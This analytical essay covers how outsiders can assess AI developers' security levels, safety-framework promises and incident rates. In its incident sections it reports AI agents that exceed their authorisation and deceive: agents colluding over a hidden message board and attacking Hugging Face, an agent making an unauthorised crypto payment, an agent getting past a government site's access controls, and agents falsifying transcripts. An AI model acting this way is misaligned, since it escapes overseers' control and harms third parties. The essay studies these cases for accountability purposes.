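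- Thiergart told her audience that a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents on the design of its chips.
- In March 2026, Anthropic's website software exposed information about its unreleased model Mythos Preview because someone had configured it wrongly. Later that month the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself, on the day Anthropic released it to a few chosen organisations.

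Only the leaks that RAND counts involved weights. The OpenAI and Google cases concerned knowledge, so they are evidence about insight security and don't rule out a high security level for weights. They also happened before any of these companies claimed to have reached a particular standard.

Anthropic's lapses in 2026 are more informative because ASL-3 had been in force for almost a year. They don't directly contradict the company's claim. The group that reached Mythos Preview could use the model, but that is different from copying its weights, and Anthropic could cut the group off once it noticed them. Still, a company at SL3 should have dealt with a weakness like the contractor's access, because RAND expects suppliers' security at that level to match the company's own. Misconfiguration is one of the 38 attack routes, and checking for it is part of SL2. None of the lapses required an intelligence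 agency, and in two of them Anthropic exposed the material by mistake.

How much such events should change an outsider's mind depends on how much more likely they are at a poorly defended company than at a well-defended one. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be at SL2 or SL3, and a certain kind of lapse has a 40% chance of happening in a given period at SL2 and a 20% chance at SL3. After one lapse, the odds are 2 to 1 that the company is at SL2. Three independent lapses would raise them to 8 to 1. If all three had the same cause, such as a rushed product launch, the odds would stay much closer to 2 to 1.

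The identity of the attacker matters even more. If the best intelligence agency in the world stole a company's weights, the company could still be at SL4, which isn't meant to stop such an agency's top-priority operations. If a teenager stole them, the company was probably not even at SL1.

The absence of known thefts is much weaker evidence. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. If a badly defended company had a 50% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and outsiders heard of one theft in ten, they would hear nothing in 95% of years, almost as often as if the company were perfectly secure.

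Anthropic's lapses in the spring are therefore a good reason to doubt that the whole company was at SL3, but a weaker reason to doubt the defences immediately around its weights.

### Working out the gap

With a required level and an estimate of the level in place, an outsider can test the required-level claim directly:

gap = required level − level in place

A positive gap means the company falls short of the requirement. The table shows the gap for dangers with a published requirement. It uses SL3 as the level in place, following the spring 2026 estimate, and SL2 as a more pessimistic alternative.

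| Capability and date | Whose requirement | Required level | Gap at SL3 | Gap at SL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons, since May 2025 | Anthropic, for the industry | about SL2 | −1 | 0 |
| The same | Anthropic, for itself (ASL-3) | about SL3 | 0 | 1 |
| The riskiest internal models, spring 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | SL4 | 1 | 2 |
| Automated AI research, possibly early 2027 | Anthropic, for the industry; Google DeepMind | about SL4 | 1 | 2 |
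| The same | Thiergart and colleagues | SL5 | 2 | 3 |

Two of these translations are approximate. Anthropic's industry recommendation for known weapons counts as SL2 here because it is for precautions against "opportunistic" theft, the word RAND uses for SL2. ASL-3 counts as SL3 despite the exception for insiders. The rows for early 2027 assume that security doesn't improve before then.

The same company can be one security level above the requirement or two below it, depending on the danger and on who sets the requirement. For weapons that already exist, the developers roughly meet the published requirements if they are at SL3. For automated AI research, they fall short of every requirement in the table, even on the more generous estimate of their security, and the only disagreement is about how far short they fall.

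Some people think SL4 would be too low for automated research. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a forum post about what success in AI safety would involve, objected that SL4 stops only routine attacks by states, although a model that greatly speeds up AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority attack. Thiergart and colleagues take the same view, since their main example of a company that needs SL5 is one about to automate its research fully.

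Anthropic's own recommendation partly supports them. Anthropic says a developer at this stage should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make any group, even one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4, as RAND defines it, is a weaker standard. Anthropic adds that developers need not defend against attackers bound by a credible safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the leading states had joined one. Otherwise, the goal seems to require SL5.

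The easiest way for a company to close the gap on paper is to lower the requirement. If the standard is the company's own plans, it has no gap whenever it carries them out. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments only make sense if other companies match them. Version 2.2 of the policy required at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop theft by states, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Version 3.4 only recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow that recommendation alone. A company with such a model and ASL-3 security would fall short of the 2025 requirement but might meet the company's 2026 plan.

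Knowing which attackers a company may fail to stop is more useful than counting the levels between the security it needs and the security it has. A company that needs SL4 and has SL3, for example, cannot count on stopping the routine operations of foreign intelligence services. RAND notes that cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next, so moving from SL4 to SL5 takes far more work than moving from SL1 to SL2, even though both are gaps of one level.

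The level in place can also fall without any change at the company, because it depends on what attackers can do. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack shrank from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that installed RAND's SL3 measures in 2024 and updated its software every week may have been safe from criminal gangs then and vulnerable to them two years later. An estimate of the level in place should therefore include a date, as a requirement should.

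Anthropic publishes dates for both the capabilities it expects and the security it plans, so outsiders can check whether the security would arrive in time. In the October 2026 update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but doesn't say which RAND level they would achieve. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks, which are central to SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had postponed the matching physical security. If automated research arrives in early 2027 and SL5 becomes available in 2028 or 2029, developers will have to either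 wait or operate for roughly one to three years below the level that the task force considers necessary.

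## Promises in safety frameworks and whether they bind

Most of the requirements for a developer's protections come from its own safety framework, which it can rewrite. Frameworks are still the closest thing to a public promise that protections will grow with capability, because they specify which protections must be in place before the company trains or releases a model that crosses a capability threshold. These requirements increase as models improve, whereas a company could keep a fixed promise, such as doubling its safety staff, while its models became ten times as dangerous.

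By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and eight described conditions under which they would halt development.

The first framework, which Anthropic (2023) released in September 2023, set out a simple way to stop training before a model became dangerous. The company promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that they gave a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units, so the tests give a warning from 100. A test at 99 units gives no warning, but the next test comes at 396, before the danger begins. After a warning, Anthropic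 would pause training until the protections for the next level were ready.

A safety margin works only if someone can estimate where the danger begins. Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

### How to track the clauses

An outsider can check promises like these with saved copies and a spreadsheet.

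1. Archive each version when it appears. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and links marked-up comparisons for several small updates, but lists none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Web pages that a company edits in place need saving more often.

2. Extract every clause of the form "if this capability, then this protection". Note the deadline, who decides whether a model has the capability, and any exceptions, which are often in footnotes.

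3. Mark each clause as binding, conditional or aspirational. In a binding clause the company says it will do something whatever others do. A conditional clause depends on something outside the company, such as its rivals' behaviour. An aspirational clause contains an aim or a recommendation.

4. Record the dates on which the protection was ready, the model crossed the threshold and the company last changed the clause. Then calculate

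lead time = date of crossing the threshold − date the protection was ready

A positive lead time means the company kept its promise, and a negative one means the protection came late. If the company weakened or removed the clause before any model crossed the threshold, the entry should be "changed first", not "kept".

Calling a promise "binding" describes only its wording. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but a company can still change what its framework requires. The company also usually decides when a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it announces that it can no longer rule out a capability, the date of that announcement is the safest one to use for the crossing.

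### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2026

The table applies the procedure to the main promises in three versions of Anthropic's policy.

| Promise | September 2023 (1.0) | May 2025 (2.2) | February 2026 (3.0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if the required protections aren't ready | Binding, except in an extreme emergency | Conditional | Conditional, in fewer cases | Changed first |
| Manage finances so that the company can afford a pause | Binding | Only a promise to prepare "internal stakeholders" for pauses | None | Changed first |
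| Define tests for ASL-4 before training a model that needs ASL-3 | Binding | None | None | Changed first |
| ASL-3 protections for models that help novices make weapons | Binding | Conditional, with fewer insiders covered | Binding | In force since May 2025 |
| A written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable, once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | None | Conditional | Aspirational, at a higher threshold | Changed first |
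| Security against theft by states, once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | None | Conditional | Aspirational | Changed first |
| A report on overall risk every three to six months | None | None | Binding | First report in February 2026 |

A footnote makes the 2025 promises conditional. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to GovAI, this exception dates from the second version of the policy, in October 2024. The 2023 exception was much narrower, covering emergencies such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. So Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause well before removing it.

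Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4 on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it put ASL-3 into force. On the same day it did part of the promised work by adding a new weapons threshold and splitting its threshold for automated AI research in two. But GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the protections that ASL-4 would require.

Outsiders could have checked Anthropic's promise about finances against its accounts. Its prospectus lists roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, which would make a long pause very hard to afford.

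In October 2024 Anthropic also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the danger minimal, which seems right for the three-day delay. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. A tracker should record the relaxed rule as well as the missed deadline, because a company that loosens a rule after each miss can still appear to comply.

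### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development or release. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, Anthropic promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

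These conditions leave out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which its rivals are close behind and careless. A single reckless competitor releases it from both promises. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence about competitors is clear enough, and it warns that it will often have too little information to tell. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too. In the current text, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, an aspiration that leaves it free to decide against pausing.

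Anthropic also makes a promise about today's models. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. The new monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August is a natural test of this promise. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's next risk report compares the two companies' monitoring.

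The remaining binding promises mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic's risk reports must cover the models on sale and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that it consults on changes to the policy. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

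Later versions strengthened one check and weakened another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Until July, the company shared the complete reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. This protects secrets better but leaves fewer people who can see what is withheld from the public and object to it.

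### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic's justification is that the danger from AI depends on all the leading developers, so they face a collective-action problem, in which none can achieve alone what all could achieve together. If one stopped to build protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore promises only what it expects to achieve whatever others do, and recommends the rest to the whole industry, ideally with outside bodies judging whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

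The argument against a pause depends on how much Anthropic reduces its rivals' risk. Suppose the rivals create 9 units of risk and Anthropic creates 1. If Anthropic's research and example reduce the rivals' risk by 20%, the total is 8.2 with Anthropic in the race and 9 without it, so a pause would do harm. If they reduce it by only 5%, the total with Anthropic is 9.55, and a pause would help. With these numbers, the argument succeeds only if Anthropic reduces its rivals' risk by more than a ninth. It is weaker if Anthropic's presence also makes the rivals hurry.

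Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives several more reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the thresholds for protection that could withstand state attackers. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business severely enough to have a similar effect.

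He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else. A company may spend a long time unable either to show that the risk is low or to convince others that it is high, and if it paused then, it might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic reached that position over biological weapons in May 2025. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

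The old policy also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

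Finally, he thinks impossible goals motivate people less than difficult ones. The promise of ASL-3 led many departments to work together on filters against jailbreaks, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without something like that promise. The ASL-4 goals were so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared.

### The objections

Anthropic had once rejected part of this reasoning. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, it said it would not use the danger of other companies' models as a reason to relax its protections, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that the danger of those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

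Some critics consider the change a broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that almost nobody wants Anthropic to make a senseless pause just because it once said it would, but he still faults the company for making promises it was inevitably going to break. That seems fair, and it means Anthropic's statements about what it will do under future pressure deserve less weight than they did in 2023.

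GovAI objects that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. It also argues that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then defends the release would attract less attention. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. It adds that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

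GovAI came to view the change more favourably. It had never thought a pause likely, and it prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. This is a good defence of changing the text, but it also implies that the old promise was worth less than many readers believed.

Karnofsky's remark about pressure supports a different remedy from the one Anthropic chose. If a serious consequence distorts the company's judgment of its own models, the company can remove the consequence, as Anthropic did, or let someone else make the judgment.

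### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates, in place of distant requirements. It describes these as public goals on which it will grade its own progress, not as hard commitments, so they count as aspirational. The dates still make them easier to check than most of the old promises. The table gives their status in Anthropic's update of 19 October 2026, the latest in its log.

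| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | Spring 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Internal report on how keeping data for longer could improve safeguards | Spring 2026 | Done on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of the security projects | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done, logged on 8 July |
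| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Internal testers who outperform the public at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Done early |
| Automatic investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |
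| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not publishing one | 15 January 2027 | Open |

Anthropic had closed six of its goals by October and counts five of them as achieved, one after postponing the deadline by four and a half months. This is a respectable record for public goals, but Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve and graded all six itself.

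The retired goal concerned alignment. Anthropic had planned to check its training data systematically against Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and principles it wants the model to have. It checked a sample and found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing the check routinely. It also admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. Since October, the roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, only a standing promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a newer one. That is a large gap, because the plan covers a period in which Anthropic expects AI to take over much of its research.

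Saved copies can also clear a company of suspicion. In July, Anthropic changed a deadline for the security projects from 15 to 30 September and said the earlier date was a typo. A saved copy of Anthropic's May roadmap supports this, because its log already gives 30 September as the new date.

### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that its limits on releasing risky models depend partly on what rivals have released. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate precautions, and a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

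When METR compared companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind's and Meta's both included conditions for halting development. Meta had written that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. In 2026, a panel of outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that both companies, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or removed such commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the panel as calling this "moving the goalposts". The panel includes prominent advocates of stricter control, and Axios doesn't quote the old and new clauses side by side, so the finding is better evidence that all four companies weakened their commitments than of how much each one did.

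### Ways to game a promise

Vague thresholds give a company the most room for interpretation. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice make a weapon. Meta based its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could argue that an ability available elsewhere doesn't count. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical test scores instead. Scores are easier for outsiders to check, but a company can choose a test on which its models do badly.

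A company can also redefine a threshold as its models approach it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its safety framework and kept only a higher one. It had published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which was some of what the old threshold would have required. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the next model would have crossed the old threshold.

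Anthropic reworded the remaining research threshold in April and again in July, when early 2027 was already a plausible date for reaching it. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts it as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so twice the pace would be 81-fold.

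Suppose growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth. This doesn't meet the threshold under the July wording, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. The explanation is coherent, but the research system in this example would be just as attractive to a thief as one that had produced 81-fold growth.

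The threshold for new kinds of biological weapons probably also became harder to reach. In February, a model met it by giving significant help to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since May, the model must be able to replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of specialists in the world have. Anthropic made the change to describe the danger more accurately. A tracker should test the latest model against both wordings and note whether the results differ.

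Some goals are almost impossible to fail to meet. For example, Anthropic will meet its January goal on the pace of AI development if it publishes either a proposal or an explanation for not having one.

Self-assessment makes all of these easier, because the company itself decides whether to make findings that would hurt it. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is unusually direct evidence that this conflict of interest matters, and it comes from a supporter of the company. Using an outside assessor, with fixed wording and a set date, would remove most of the opportunity to do these things.

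### Costs as evidence

A promise costs a careless company no more to write than a careful one, so it does little to tell them apart. A delay that costs revenue sets a minimum on how much the company values the safety it gains:

value placed on safety ≥ cost of the delay − other gains from the delay

Suppose a company loses $300 million in sales by holding back a model, but earns $200 million by using the freed chips to serve customers of its older models and gains publicity worth $50 million. The delay then shows only that the company valued the added safety at $50 million or more. Commercial advantage and a shortage of compute are the main rival explanations for a delay because both increase the gains unrelated to safety. The value a company places on safety also includes its fear of lawsuits and regulators, which can protect the public just as well but may disappear when attention moves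 on.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is mixed evidence on whether such promises bind. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and describes this as the company's first pause of any AI development for safety. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest run for longer, until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

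A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the pause. A company short of chips would be more likely to cut experiments than training for its next products, but OpenAI paused the latter and continued with smaller training jobs. It also introduced monitoring that uses extra compute. A commercial motive is harder to rule out, because announcing that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the timing of Astra's release was already unclear, so nobody outside the company can tell how many days of sales it lost.

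It is also uncertain whether the framework caused the pause. Constantin names both the July breach at Hugging Face and the Astra results as causes. OpenAI described the two-week pause on 18 August. If it had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, three days before the company announced its conclusion about the threshold. The breach would then have been the more important cause, at least at first.

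The pause also tests a prediction by Karnofsky, who wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow development by a significant amount because of such a policy. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so he can reasonably claim to have been right. But a company can evidently pause briefly on its own, because OpenAI stopped while its rivals continued. Anthropic said the same month that it had no need to slow down.

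OpenAI's next decision is somewhat stronger evidence, because this time the release had a planned date. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. According to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A shortage of compute is again an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI had enough chips to release the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Ordinary quality control is more plausible. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about its reputation might also have shelved the model. OpenAI also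 gave up less by shelving it because a successor followed so quickly.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest case in which a lack of compute might help explain a decision made on safety grounds. The company cited a leap in hacking ability and offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. But restricting access also suits a company that cannot serve everyone, and exclusivity makes a product more desirable. The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

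What changed when the restriction ended can help separate the explanations. If compute was the problem, wider access should follow the arrival of new chips, and if misuse was the problem, it should follow new safeguards. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This fits the misuse explanation better, though not perfectly, because a weaker model is usually cheaper to run. Anthropic could also use Mythos for its own work during the restriction, so it could keep some of the model's commercial value while its customers waited.

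Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability, though no threshold in the company's policy required it to. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed hacking only as an ability to keep under assessment, and version 3.0 removed it less than two months before the model was held back. Someone who tracked only the policy's clauses that spring would have recorded a weaker commitment on hacking and missed the most expensive precaution Anthropic took.

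## Counting incidents and turning counts into rates

Safety frameworks and security levels describe what a company has prepared for, and incidents are evidence of how well those preparations work. Testing the harm-rate claim, that models do more damage per use than they used to, requires a count of harmful events, a measure of use and a rough estimate of how many harmful events went uncounted. Outsiders have rough figures for recorded events and use, but almost no information about how many events went uncounted.

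### How an event gets into a count

The most cited count comes from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors check that AI was involved enough in each submitted case for it to qualify. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after staying below 100 a year until 2022. Stanford HAI considers the database's records reliable but warns that the editors add cases slowly and that English-language media and prominent incidents dominate.

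The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news reports in many languages and uses AI to write the summaries, as in its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). The monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the half-year to January 2026, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Most of that difference must come from the method of collection, since both cover AI incidents worldwide.

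Threat reports, such as Anthropic's of September 2026, are the main public source on misuse. In these reports, AI developers describe customers they caught using their models for fraud, hacking or other crimes. A case is included only if the company notices the account, works out what the customer was doing and decides to publish it. The reports are therefore useful for learning how criminals use AI, but the number of cases in them can't be turned into a rate of misuse.

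On 16 September 2026, OpenAI began a regular series on its own misbehaving agents with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve third parties, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders. The scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can choose not to disclose a case (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

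By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

One case on this list can cover several events. During the training of one unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 notes the model had written to itself to disregard its normal constraints, and published them as a single case. Another case covers uploads of data to public websites on two occasions, months apart. If a company divided the same events into more cases, its list would be longer even though its agents had behaved the same way.

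### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, would also be one entry in a database, even though it is the most serious case so far by OpenAI's account. The most detailed outside account of the attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, including one it never meant to release. It ran tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in shared software. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging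 Face, mainly to find out how the test would be scored. Some recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, but continued anyway.

The agents gained nothing by it. They already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them, and OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The first warning came weeks earlier, in late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When the shared software broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant this was. They had the software rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's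 own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in a day later.

The incident supports the required-level claim only for models that companies test internally with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had relied on isolating the agents, and the isolation failed. OpenAI also had a warning about six weeks before the attack, so better detection alone would not have been enough. Somebody also had to pass the warning on to the people who could stop the tests. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents came from both missing security controls and models that improved faster than expected. Many security experts put more weight on the missing controls and say that basic ones could have prevented many of these incidents.

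METR's account deserves more weight than OpenAI's own, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation of the incident or its planned fixes.

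### Dividing by use

Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, since 362 ÷ 233 is about 1.55. The change in the rate is

change in rate = growth in incidents ÷ growth in use

so incidents per use went up only if use grew by less than 55%.

Nobody publishes a measure of use that matches the database's coverage, which ranges from chatbots to deepfakes. Computing capacity is a rough substitute. Epoch AI's year-end estimates for OpenAI imply that its average capacity grew about 3.1-fold, from about 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.25 in 2025. Incidents grew 1.55-fold, so by this measure incidents per unit of capacity fell by about half.

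This is one company's capacity, and much of it went to research rather than to customers. But the rate would have stayed level if customers' use had grown only about half as fast as capacity, so a fall in the rate is plausible, though far from established. The 55% rise alone doesn't prove that AI is becoming more harmful per use, because it doesn't account for growth in use.

Dividing incidents by use also suits some harms better than others. Stanford HAI describes a wave of scams in which fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. The number of such scams depends on how many criminals there are and how convincing the videos look, and hardly at all on how many people use AI for harmless tasks. A large increase in harmless use would therefore lower the rate without preventing any scams. For agents, the number of actions they take is a better denominator than the number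 of users, because each action is a chance for something to go wrong.

A survey avoids part of the problem because it starts with a fixed group. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those with incidents, however, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share that had one or two fell from 42% to 29%. The rest, who gave some other answer, fell from 28% to 21%. If many of them had more than five incidents, the average may not have risen much. The survey reached no organisations in China, and managers can report only the incidents they know about.

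### What an average hides

The invented company used earlier to compare the three claims had 60 incidents in 5 billion agent actions, or 12 per billion. One more incident, in which its agents shut down a country's payment system, would raise the annual rate only to 12.2, even though it would make that year the worst in the company's history.

Giving severe incidents more weight fixes this only after one has happened. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2% one year to 10% the next. The chance of no catastrophe in either year is 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, so the record would usually contain no sign that the danger had become five times as great.

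Amodei grants that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears what a more capable swarm could do. That fear is a forecast, and a count of past incidents can neither confirm nor refute it. Near misses are the best available evidence for such a forecast, because they are much more common than catastrophes and often have the same causes. But they help only if somebody records them, and events that did little harm are easy to leave out.

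### Why reports can double when incidents don't

A published count is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Here the chance of disclosure is the chance that the public hears of an incident once someone has detected it. In the example below, a company extends its monitoring and becomes slightly more likely to disclose incidents, while its agents misbehave as often as before.

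| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 32% |
| Chance of disclosure | 10% | 12.5% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |

Reports can also stay level while incidents double. If the company had 2,000 true incidents in the second year, detected 10% of them and disclosed 10% of those, it would again report 20. This could easily happen if agents became better at hiding what they do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve deception as well as overreach. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The chance of detection is probably lowest for the incidents that matter most, so multiplying by a single average detection rate makes the company's record look better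 than it is.

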